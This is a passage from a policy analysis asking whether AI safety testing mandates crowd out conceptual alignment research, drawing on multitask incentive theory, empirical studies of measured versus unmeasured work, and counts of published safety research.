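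The letter of encouragement also raised output, to about 9% above its level before the experiment. After allowing for differences between workers, it did not significantly increase defects. Managers could apparently get somewhat more of the measured task by showing interest in it, without paying for it or losing quality.

Two other experiments that Hong and colleagues discuss support their view that visibility matters. In one of the same factories, an earlier bonus for quantity did not reduce quality on tasks where managers could observe it. In the other experiment, the economists Chetty, Saez and Sándor paid referees for the *Journal of Public Economics* to submit their reports before a deadline. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, stayed as good. But their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly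 shorter.

Refereeing is much closer to alignment research than packing clocks is, because a referee has to decide whether an argument holds. The loss was small, and length is a crude measure of a report's quality. Still, the referees put less effort into the part of the job for which nobody could hold them to account.

### Weaker incentives for doctors in Quebec

All of these experiments strengthened a reward, but in 1999 Quebec weakened one. Most specialist doctors there had earned a fee for each service. The province began allowing hospital departments to switch to a mixed system if every doctor in the department agreed. Doctors who switched received a daily payment and, on average, 41% of the old fee for each service.

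Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, used survey and billing data to follow individual specialists from 1996 to 2000. Those who switched payment systems provided 6.15% fewer billable services and spent 2.57% fewer hours seeing patients. Services fell by more than hours, so each service took longer, by 3.81% according to the published article. The doctors also spent 7.9% more time on teaching and administration, which the old payment system had not covered.

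These results fit the multitask model, but the response was mild. The province cut the fee by about 60%, and the doctors reduced their services by about 6%. If AI companies responded this weakly to a change in incentive strength, only a very demanding mandate would displace much theoretical work. But doctors have professional norms and waiting patients, which may keep their behaviour steadier than a company's staffing plan.

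The province's new daily payment covered time spent on teaching and administration, so the increase in teaching was not purely a case of unmeasured work recovering by itself. The payment did not cover research, which hospitals or government grants usually funded. Longer appointments are only a rough sign of better care, since the figure includes time between patients. The departments also chose to switch, and one that was already planning to teach more might have found the new system attractive for that reason. Following the same doctors over time does not rule this out, because it removes only lasting differences between those who switched and those who did not.

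### Report cards and inspections in nursing homes

California's requirement that AI companies publish summaries of their risk assessments is more like a report card than a bonus. American nursing homes have had report cards since 2002, when the federal government began publishing scores for selected aspects of their care under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the government began publishing quality scores for nursing homes, scores improved on the aspects of care it published and worsened on those it did not. Families began to consider the published scores when choosing a home, so a home could attract customers by improving them. Lu found no sign that homes had cut the staff and other resources they devoted to quality. They seem to have spent about as much as before but directed it at what the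 public could see, much as the invented AI company did when it moved fifteen theorists to testing.

*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion study by Lu, found that non-profit nursing homes responded as strongly as commercial ones, despite their charitable mission. Quality improved where the government disclosed it and declined where it disclosed less. An AI company's stated commitment to safety may therefore do little to protect safety work that its customers and regulators cannot see.

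*Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) describes nursing homes that prepare for periodic inspections by adding staff and admitting fewer residents. Several important aspects of care improve, but nearly all of the changes end as soon as the inspection does. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to care on an ordinary day. They still help to distinguish better homes from worse ones, because homes that do well under inspection also tend to be better the rest of the time. Regulators thus have some reason to keep using a test even when they know that everyone prepares for it. An evaluation before a model's release might rank AI companies correctly but overstate how careful they all are.

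### Air pollution on unwatched days and in unwatched places

The American Clean Air Act regulates companies, as an AI mandate would, and pollution leaves physical traces that researchers can look for later. Many official monitors of airborne particles operate only one day in six, on a schedule the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data and found that particle levels near these monitors were about 1.6% lower on days when they were on than on days when they were off. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of violating the standard, and cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

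The 1.6% gap is small, but it is an average over many places, most of which had little to gain from a good reading. The response may have been bigger in cities that were close to a violation. The gap also compares a single kind of pollution at different times, while multitask theory is more directly about what happens to other kinds.

A factory that must cut its air emissions may put some of the waste into a river or a landfill instead. *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution* (Greenstone, 2003) looked for this in the iron and steel industry and found little evidence of it. *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) studied a broader set of plants, using the government's register of toxic releases, and found that the ratio of water pollution to air pollution rose by 177% at plants subject to stricter air rules.

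Gibson's ratio shows that the mix of pollution shifted, but it does not measure any increase in water pollution. If a plant that releases 10 tonnes into the air and 10 into a river halves its air pollution and changes nothing else, the ratio doubles although the river is no dirtier. A second result is easier to interpret because it measures air pollution directly, which rose by 11% at a company's unregulated plants when the rules tightened at an average plant of the same company.

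Greenstone's and Gibson's findings could both be right, since one industry may have fewer ways of moving its waste than manufacturing as a whole. The difference between them is a reason not to generalise from one kind of measured work at an AI company to others. A company might easily move theorists into testing for deception, which calls for similar knowledge, but find them of little use in testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

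### Targets that met their goal in English hospitals

The clearest case in which researchers looked for displacement and did not find it comes from English hospitals. In the early 2000s, the government set maximum waiting times for planned hospital treatment, published each hospital's performance and threatened the jobs of managers who missed the targets. *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (Propper and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which did not adopt the same regime.

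Waiting times fell in England relative to Scotland. Propper and colleagues checked whether hospitals had achieved this by neglecting activities that the government monitored less closely or by sending patients home in worse health, and found no evidence of either. They think targets may work where people widely agree that performance has to improve, as was the case with waiting lists in England.

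Health spending was also growing quickly at the time, which must have made it easier to treat patients sooner without taking staff from other work. England may have been doing the equivalent of the invented company hiring testers rather than reassigning theorists. Even the less monitored hospital work also left some record, because patients complain, return or die when their care gets worse, whereas a neglected question about alignment leaves none.

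### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components of petrol. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, describes the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). For more than three hours, the operators pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower without letting any out. An instrument showed the level falling while it was actually rising far above normal, and an alarm that should have alerted them did not sound.

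Liquid spilled over into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened the emergency valves. These led to a drum with a stack open to the air. The drum overflowed, and fuel shot out of the stack. A cloud of vapour spread along the ground until something ignited it, probably an idling pickup truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers close to the unit.

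The danger had been building for years. Safer refineries connect such a stack to a flare, which burns off escaping fuel. The refinery's previous owner had replaced the equipment in 1997 without adding a flare. BP's engineers proposed one in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option. The refinery's central training department had shrunk from 28 people to 8, and some operators had been working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

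However, managers watched the rate of personal injuries most closely, and it was low, so the refinery looked safe. Such injuries mostly come from falls, vehicle accidents and the like. Preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks is a separate discipline called process safety, which depends on maintenance, engineering and training. A plant's process safety can get worse for years without a major explosion, so a low injury rate is very weak evidence of good process safety. The deaths of 23 workers at Texas City in the 30 years before the explosion should have been a warning.

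After the accident, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five US refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, and had wrongly taken falling rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. According to the Chemical Safety Board, bonuses at Texas City depended much more on costs than on safety, and the safety part was based on injuries.

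The Chemical Safety Board put much of the blame on cost-cutting and pressure to produce. Effort diverted to preventing falls does not fully explain the failure to prevent explosions, since installing handrails does not use up the money for a flare. The falling injury rate did harm mostly by letting executives who wanted to save money believe that they were not giving up any safety. Similarly, good test results could make it easier for an AI company's leaders to cut theoretical work, even if no theorists were needed for testing.

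Documentation did not prevent this. The Board described a "check the box" mentality at the refinery. Staff signed off on safety requirements they had not met, so an outsider who asked for the paperwork would have received it.

### What seems to separate displacement from spillover

The table sets out the direction of each result and how closely the work resembles conceptual research.

| Case | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Resemblance to conceptual research |
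|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan teachers | Improved | No clear change | Limited: learning is broad and slow, but a second exam can test it |
| Indian teachers | Improved | Improved | Limited, for the same reason |
| Chinese workers on hourly wages | Rose | Got worse | Slight: an inspector can count defects |
| Chinese workers on piece rates | Rose slightly | No clear change | Slight |
| Journal referees | Became faster | Anonymous reports slightly shorter | Close: the job is to judge arguments |
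| Quebec doctors, with a weaker incentive | Fell | Rose | Moderate: skilled work whose quality is hard to judge |
| Nursing-home report cards | Improved | Got worse | Slight in the work, close in the type of rule |
| American air rules | Less air pollution | Some shift to water and other plants in one study, little in another | Slight: instruments can detect pollution |
| English waiting-time targets | Improved | No decline found | Moderate: professional work, but patients' health shows the results |
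| Texas City refinery | Low injury rate | Got worse | Moderate: neglect may stay hidden until a disaster |

Visibility explains more of the pattern than any other factor. Workers let quality slip when they thought nobody could trace it to them, and referees cut back on what they wrote anonymously. Unrewarded work held up or improved where other people could see it, as in the Indian schools and English hospitals. Nursing homes fit the pattern less well, because researchers, and presumably officials, could obtain data on the unreported aspects of care. But families choosing a home were unlikely to look at those data, and the report cards worked partly by influencing families' choices.

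The effect of an incentive also depends on what is measured. Reading helps with every other subject, so Indian teachers who worked to raise language scores also helped their pupils elsewhere. In Kenya, getting pupils to sit the exam raised scores without teaching them anything. It therefore makes sense to ask how a company could most easily satisfy a mandate before asking whether the mandate will displace theory.

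Spare capacity predicts results less reliably. It plausibly explains the good results in India and England, but Kenyan teachers also had plenty of it and broader learning did not improve. Spare capacity probably prevents losses more often than it produces gains.

All of this evidence has a bias that is hard to remove, because economists can study neglected work only if they can measure it themselves, with an exam, an inspector or a satellite. Even studies of how funders pay scientists have to rely on something countable, such as citations. No inspector could measure most conceptual alignment research, so the studies leave out the kind of work that the theory predicts will be neglected most. They may therefore understate the problem.

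However, a theorist is less anonymous than a worker packing clocks. The head of safety reads the memos and knows who wrote them, and colleagues notice when a good theorist stops producing ideas. Within the company, conceptual research is more like the referee's signed recommendation to the editor, which did not suffer, but to a regulator or customer it is more like the quality of the clocks. The evidence thus gives more reason to fear displacement when company leaders choose the number of theorists with outsiders in mind than when a head of safety who values theory chooses it.

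## Whether conceptual alignment research is neglected, and why

A mandate can displace only the theorists a company already has or would have hired, and the leading AI companies were publishing little theory well before any of today's mandates. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. Of these, 39% were about human feedback (training models on people's judgements of their answers), 24% were about interpretability, and 11% were about evaluations. Only two (3%) were about "safety by design", the category that includes the foundations of agency.

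Because companies keep some research private, Delaney and colleagues also considered what a company gains from each kind of research. Research may improve the company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulations, or make its products more useful. The table gives their assessment of four kinds.

| Kind of research | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
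| Human feedback | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer answers that a law might prohibit | Much more helpful models |
| Interpretability | Little effect on customers, but helps with hiring | May help companies meet rules on explaining decisions | Indirect, but possibly large |
| Evaluations | Support for the company's claims of safety | Growing legal demand | Some insight into improving models |
| Safety by design | Little public attention | Hard for a law to require | Little benefit to current models |

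Safety by design does poorly on all three. Delaney and colleagues describe it as "not amenable to being mandated by regulation", although a government might eventually require an approach that had produced promising results. They expect companies to keep neglecting it and suggest it might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or universities.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

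The 2025 edition of an annual review of the whole technical AI safety field covers the year to the end of November. It lists 183 outputs under evaluations and 65 under theory, or 24% and 8% of roughly 770 listings, some of which appear under more than one heading. In *Methodology*, the review team says evaluations now have a top-level section because the subject is so massive.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, twice as many as in 2022. Organisations that specialise in evaluations employ 100 of them, and those that specialise in agent foundations or other theory employ 12. The theory figure would be 22 if the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a centre of such research, had not closed its technical programme in 2024.

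The author's staff numbers are rough guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. Each organisation was given a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as working on interpretability, even if some work on theory. Readers also thought the numbers for the big companies were too low.

Half of the 100 evaluators work for the UK's AI Security Institute, so at least some of the official demand for testing has created new government jobs. These jobs don't necessarily take anyone away from theoretical work at companies.

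Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (about 1,290). Over the same period, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. These shares imply about six papers on agent foundations in 2020 and about eight in 2025, so the topic's share fell because other safety research grew.

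So theory did not shrink at these conferences, but almost all of the field's growth was in other subjects. If crowding out means a fall in the amount of unmeasured work, these figures show none. But we cannot infer from them how many of the newcomers would have become theorists if other topics had been less attractive.

Theory looks less rare in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which counts safety research by strategy. It lists 203 items on the science of evaluations, and the same number on decision theory, game-theoretic models, bounded rationality and the formal theory of corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) combined. But the science of evaluations is only one part of evaluation work, and much of game theory and decision theory consists of proofs, which people can check. How rare conceptual research is depends a good deal on what counts as conceptual.

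### What a count of papers leaves out

Suppose that each of the invented company's 60 testers writes two papers a year, and each of its 40 theorists writes one every two years. The theorists make up 40% of the staff but write only 20 of the 140 papers a year, or 14%. If the company keeps half of the theorists' papers as internal memos, their share of the published papers drops to 8%. Anyone who judged the company by its publications would greatly underestimate how many of its staff are theorists.

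The annual review left out private documents. It tried to include early-stage and illegible research, but acknowledges that it "mostly capture[s] legible work on legible problems". This limitation is related to Wei Dai's worry about problems whose importance is hard to see, since a review will seldom give a separate heading to a problem that few people recognise.

Counts of alignment research sometimes exclude theory because of how they are designed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to check how alignment papers handle evidence, using a sample from four areas: human feedback, testing, interpretability and robustness. None of these areas is conceptual, so the results will not cover the standards of conceptual work.

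Sorting research into categories can also hide conceptual work. Delaney and colleagues put research on debate under human feedback, and they cite a review of philosophical arguments about whether AI systems will seek power as an example of research on power-seeking. Some of that work could reasonably be counted as conceptual.

Errors matter more when the numbers are this small. In *IAPS*, a forum post about the 80-paper count, Stein-Perlman (2024) calls counting papers crude because it ignores quality and misses work in other forms. In the comments, a Google DeepMind researcher listed three of the company's interpretability papers that the search had missed. If the search had also missed two papers on agency, the true share of safety by design would have been nearly 5%, almost double the published figure.

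Counts are also hard to compare over time. The annual review grew from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. Its makers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would explain only 60 of the 500 additional links, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. Changes in secrecy can also affect the counts. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that companies and universities published less generative AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. A drop in published theory might therefore mean only that a company had become more secretive.

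For these reasons, the true share of conceptual research is probably higher than 3% or 8%. It is still unlikely to be close to the share of evaluations, because the gap is even larger in the staff estimates, which depend less on publication.

### The imbalance is older than the mandates

The count of 80 papers ends in July 2024, so laws that came into force later cannot have caused the pattern in them. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Even the counts for 2025 mostly describe research that companies and universities had started before either date.

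Companies preparing early for a safety law should mainly have produced evaluations, but only nine of the 80 papers were about evaluations, while 50 were about human feedback or interpretability. Companies did have some warning of regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most advanced models to share their safety test results with the government, and the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024.

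The scarcity of theory is therefore not evidence that mandates displace it, but it does affect how much harm a mandate could do. A company with three theorists has fewer to lose than one with forty, but losing any one of them would probably matter more.

### Commercial usefulness

The simplest explanation for the imbalance is that companies prefer safety research that improves their products. This explanation fits research on human feedback, the largest category, very well.

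*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes how alignment research there turned into engineering. Some of the theorists who had proposed debate and similar methods around 2018 spent their time training language models on human feedback. This work led to InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Another project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet, partly on the argument that looking things up would make it more honest. According to the essay, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

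OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. A company with no interest in safety would have wanted that result too. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method, has argued that it was not very important to ChatGPT's success. The essay is also one participant's critical account. But the method did make models more pleasant to use, and the change in direction came years before any of the mandates.

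Commercial usefulness explains the amount of interpretability research less well. Customers hardly notice this research and it benefits products only indirectly, yet nearly a quarter of the papers were about it. Anthropic wrote most of those, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the large share may reflect the company's values and history more than general corporate incentives. If so, leaders who care about a kind of research can keep it going without much commercial reason. The same could be true of theory at a company whose head of safety believes in it.

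### Publication and hiring

Interpretability also helps a company recruit, because technical people can recognise an impressive result. A good conceptual argument is less likely to help with recruiting, since it would impress fewer people, and those people often disagree about it.

Researchers outside the companies face a similar pressure. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. A student who needs a conference paper to get a job therefore has good reason to choose a question that can be studied with such metrics. The figure does not prove that conferences reject theoretical work, since theorists may prefer to post on forums. But even the new alignment journal, which seeks conceptual papers, has hesitated over philosophical ones because they might make it look less rigorous.

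Some critics think the field instead neglects high-stakes uses of AI and risks such as misinformation. Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from generative AI research at five companies and six universities. The companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with high-stakes uses, such as medicine and finance, or risks such as misinformation and persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people who concentrate on the model itself because they fear that AI could destroy humanity. On this view, the fears behind much conceptual alignment research have influenced companies too much.

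Direct harms to society come up in 78% of the ethics papers that Silva classified, but in only 11% of the safety papers. Theory and the study of deployed systems may both have too few researchers, because companies have little commercial reason to publish on either. But there is no agreement about which neglected subject a regulator should put first.

### Searching where the light is

In December 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a much harsher explanation, *The Field of AI Alignment*. It opens with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth accuses most alignment researchers of working on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive.

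Wentworth's main argument is about who stays in the field. In the example, Alice and Bob are new researchers with short grants. Alice studies how to extract a model's knowledge when its answers do not reflect that knowledge. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance work. Bob studies debate and gets some modest results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. Neither has made a mistake by the usual standards, but the field has lost the person who was working on the harder problem.

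This could change a field quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and that each year a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second stay. After two years, about six people are still working on hard problems and 56 on easy ones. This shift can happen without anyone being reassigned or switching problems.

The funders Wentworth describes face the same problem as the school in Holmström and Milgrom's example. They can see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can't easily measure what his work contributes to safety. The multitask problem may therefore already be shaping alignment research through grants, even without regulation. A mandate for documented tests would add to this pressure, but repealing it probably wouldn't revive theoretical work, because funders would still prefer visible results.

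Wentworth also imagines the head of an AI company choosing between two safety thinkers. One has a theory that implies the company should stop racing to build powerful AI, and the other has a theory that might be read as allowing it. The head adopts the second theory because of what the two theories conclude, not because of how hard the research is to measure. A better way to evaluate conceptual work would therefore not make the first theory more attractive to the company.

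Wentworth also believes that many researchers avoid the hard part of a problem when they see no way to begin, and then find reasons to do something easier. He blames this on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which are part of a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He thinks progress on the core problems takes roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD.

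The evidence for all this is thin. Wentworth assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong problems, refers readers elsewhere for the case, and admits to speculating about other people's thinking. A later reviewer on the forum where he published his essay says that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a leading training programme. The same reviewer thinks much of what Wentworth criticises is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can solve. Another reviewer finds the essay insightful but thinks that people can do great alignment research by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

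The drunk in the streetlight joke knows he dropped his keys in the park, but nobody knows where the solution to alignment is, so working where progress is possible may be the best available strategy. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might be the right ones. His account of how people leave the field is plausible even if he is wrong about which problems matter, but only someone who agrees with him about those problems should call the result a failure.

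### Has theory delivered less?

Conceptual research may also be scarce because it has not produced enough to justify more. MIRI had strong reason to defend this research, but it left the area on its own judgement, rather than a regulator's, after becoming increasingly pessimistic that the work would yield significant results in time.

The way AI developed also weakened one argument for theory. Some theorists had hoped to design safe systems from a proper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought companies might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about what intelligence is, and *What just happened?* says this prediction has held up so far. The essay is still enthusiastic about research on agency as a way to align the neural networks that companies are already building. Even if people can build a capable system without a theory of goals, they could still need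 one to know whether the system's goals are safe.

Theory's record is also harder to judge than it seems, because when a conceptual proposal succeeds, researchers start testing it and reviewers then count the results as empirical. The annual review, for example, lists six outputs on debate, all outside its theory section. The work still classed as theory is mostly work that nobody has yet been able to test. MIRI's complaint was also partly about time. An approach that needs thirty years is a poor choice if powerful AI arrives in five, but that doesn't make the approach worthless.

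Whether theory is neglected depends on how much one more theorist would add, not on the share of researchers who are theorists. For a rough estimate, we can assume, as before, that a group's output is the square root of its size. With 12 people in theory and 100 in evaluations, one more theorist would then increase theory output by about 2.9 times as much as one more evaluator would increase evaluation output. The theorist is therefore the better hire if a unit of theory output is worth more than about 35% of a unit of evaluation output.

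The figure will be below 35% for people who consider conceptual research nearly irrelevant and far above that for people who consider it essential. Carlsmith thinks such work is useful but may not be critical in the next few years, which could put the figure on either side of 35%. The calculation also assumes that the next theorist would be about as good as the first twelve, which Wentworth would doubt.

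Commercial usefulness seems to best explain what companies publish, because it accounts for the largest category and the timing. It explains little about the choices of universities and non-profits. Selection by visible results and sincere doubts about theory probably matter more there, and like commercial usefulness, they could discourage conceptual work without a mandate.

### The missing test

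No published study appears to have measured whether a mandate moves AI researchers away from unmeasured work. Recent research on AI regulation offers models and arguments instead. Tsoy, for example, derives how rules change total investment in safety, but not how a company divides that investment.

A convincing test would compare companies before and after a law. Researchers would need staffing records, perhaps quarterly from 2024 to 2027, that separate testing, theory and other safety work. They would also need records from developers the law doesn't cover, in case the number of theorists was changing everywhere. Most of the duties in California's law apply only to large developers, so smaller ones could serve as the comparison.

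Suppose the average number of theorists falls from 40 to 30 at the large companies and from 20 to 18, or 10%, at the smaller ones. If the large companies would also have lost 10% without the law, they would have had 36 theorists, so the law accounts for six of the ten they lost.

The study should also track where individual theorists go. The multitask model predicts that they will move to testing. If they move to product teams, commercial pressure is a likelier cause, and if they leave for universities, the public may still get their research. A company might also displace theoretical work without anyone changing jobs, by hiring testers where it would once have hired theorists.

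The date of any change matters because the rival explanations predict a gradual drift that began years ago, while a mandate should cause a break in the trend, with a bigger break at companies that had to do more to comply. Companies may start to prepare once a law looks likely, so the baseline would have to end well before the law takes effect.

The study faces serious obstacles. The European rules also cover some smaller developers, which makes those developers a poor comparison group, and AI agents are changing how many testers all developers need. There are also very few large companies. If there were five, and ordinary turnover changed the number of theorists at each by about five a year, chance could shift the average per company by four in either direction, and the study could miss the loss of a tenth of the theorists.

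A study within a single company might work better. California's transparency reports are due at each release, so researchers could check whether theorists spend the preceding weeks on testing and then return to their own work. American nursing homes similarly add staff around inspections. Because companies already tested models before releases, researchers would have to check whether the pattern became stronger after January 2026. Such a study would detect temporary displacement but could miss a permanent change in hiring.

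Either study would need better records than companies now seem to keep. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety rests on best-effort labels for a single week. Theorists use so little computing power that even a perfect figure would be almost useless for measuring their work. Staff time would be a better measure, provided that outsiders sorted the projects without knowing which came before the law.

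Repeating the 80-paper count would take much less work, since Delaney and colleagues published their data and code. But a category that began with two papers can halve if one person changes jobs. The laws also affect what companies publish. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so public evidence of testing would increase even if companies did no more testing.

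## Weaker incentives, separate organisations and limits on competing work

Nobody has yet compared AI companies' staffing before and after a safety law, and legislators are acting without that evidence. The theory that predicts the displacement of unmeasured work also offers some ways to guard against it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a principal who cannot measure some of the work can still change the reward for the work that is measured, and can also decide who does which tasks, which other activities to forbid, and who bears the loss if neglected work later causes harm.

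### A lighter duty to test

The simplest remedy is to require less measured work. Whether this helps depends on what companies would do without a law. Suppose a careful AI company has the teacher's costs from the worked example, so it voluntarily does 0.67 units each of testing and theory. A careless company finds both kinds of work a pure burden, with a cost of ½(t1² + t2²) + ½t1t2, so without a law it does neither.

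| Testing the law requires | Careful company: testing | Careful company: theory | Careless company: testing | Careless company: theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

If a unit of theory is worth twice as much as a unit of testing, a minimum of 1 lowers the joint surplus at the careful company by 0.04 and raises it at the careless one by 0.50, so the law would do more harm than good only if careful companies outnumbered careless ones by more than twelve to one. If theory is worth three times as much as testing, that threshold falls to about two and a half to one.

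A minimum of 0.67 displaces no theory and still raises the surplus at the careless company by 0.44. With one company of each kind, the two minimums do about equally well if theory is worth twice as much as testing, and the lower one is clearly better if theory is worth three times as much. A regulator worried about theory therefore has good reason to require roughly what careful companies already do.

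California's SB 53 comes close to this for companies that had already published safety frameworks. But because each company writes its own framework, a careless one can promise very little. The same modest minimum for every company would make careless ones test more.

Lighter testing duties protect theoretical work only if companies would do some of it without being required to. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, says that the public cannot trust the most powerful AI companies to take reasonable care. If that is right, weakening the duty to test would reduce testing and protect hardly any theoretical work.

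### Why two identical workers should have different jobs

A principal can also keep strong rewards for measured work and give the unmeasured work to someone else. Suppose a head of safety employs two researchers. Each is content to do 1 unit of work for a fixed salary. With a reward of 1 per test, each would do 2 units, all of it testing.

| Arrangement | Tests | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Both on a fixed salary, each asked to do half of each | 1 | 1 |
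| Both paid per test and free to choose | 4 | 0 |
| One paid per test, the other on a fixed salary for theory alone | 2 | 1 |

Separating the jobs doubles the amount of testing compared with paying two fixed salaries, without reducing the amount of theory. The extra unit of testing is worth 1 and costs the tester ½. This works only if the theorist cannot earn the tester's reward.

Propositions 5 to 7 of *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* develop this idea for many small tasks that two identical workers could share. Every task has some measure, but some measures are noisier than others. Proposition 5 states that only one worker should be responsible for each task. Rewarding a worker for a task makes their pay depend partly on luck, because the measure is noisy. If two workers share the task, both bear that risk instead of one.

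Under Proposition 6, if the workers have different workloads, the one with less to do should take the tasks that are hardest to measure. Proposition 7 is that their workloads should differ, which seems odd because the workers are equally able and equally averse to risk.

Suppose there are 20 one-hour tasks, ten with perfect measures and ten with noisy ones. Working T hours costs a worker T²/20, so one more hour costs about 1 after ten hours and about 0.9 after nine. The hourly reward has to equal the cost of one more hour, and it has to be the same for every task in a job, or the worker would drop the tasks that pay less. For each noisy task, let the risk premium be 0.4 times the square of the reward.

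| Hours worked | Who does the noisy tasks | Cost of the work | Cost of the risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | Shared equally | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 10 and 10 | One worker does all ten | 10.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 9 and 11 | Each worker's hours are half noisy tasks | 10.1 | 4.1 | 14.2 |
| 9 and 11 | The 9-hour worker does nine, the other does one | 10.1 | 3.4 | 13.5 |

When both work ten hours, both need a reward of 1, and it makes no difference who does the noisy tasks. A worker with only nine hours needs a reward of 0.9, so luck in the measures changes that worker's pay less. The uneven hours raise the cost of the work by 0.1 but lower the cost of risk by 0.6. Identical jobs are wasteful because they force the principal to attach the same reward to precise measures and noisy ones.

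An AI company could apply this by giving its 60 testers deadlines and targets while paying its 40 theorists a fixed salary and ignoring report counts when it promotes them. Theorists would then have less career incentive to switch to testing. But the company still decides how big each group is, and it can shrink the theory group to meet a testing requirement, however well it has designed the theorists' jobs. To the regulator, the company is still a single agent with both tasks, so separating the tasks at that level means paying someone outside the company to do theory.

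### Public and philanthropic money for theory

At least one AI company favours such a division of labour. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that leading companies are uniquely placed to do research that needs their newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI wants independent teams to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. It made these points when announcing a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute set up in July 2025.

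The fund started with over £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average grant could be about £450,000. The backers also include Anthropic, Microsoft, and Canadian and Australian public bodies.

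The Alignment Project says its research agenda concentrates on areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". Some projects are theoretical. Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford University will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives around AI systems, including what those systems should remember or forget. Others are closer to engineering. LawZero, a non-profit, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and two Stanford physicists are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

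The fund therefore supports a good deal of mathematics and experiment as well as conceptual research, so less than the full £27 million goes to work that people can judge only by argument. But the fund still pays for research that no mandate would require.

It is less clear how long the money will last. In February the UK government promised a second round for the summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The UK AI Security Institute now says that applications are closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*). A theorist with a permanent job at an AI company would take a considerable risk by leaving it for a fund like this.

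Public money can also come with strong incentives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* explains that another of the institute's programmes, the Challenge Fund, pays researchers monthly in arrears if they submit reports on milestones. The fund also expects updates against performance metrics. These terms may suit a project to test defences against hackers. But a theorist who spends eight months finding out that a method cannot work would face the same incentives that separation was meant to remove.

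Philanthropists have recently committed much more money. Resolution, a non-profit founded in 2026, combines alignment theory with experiments. Its founders came from Timaeus, a smaller non-profit, and from the UK institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, the whole grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

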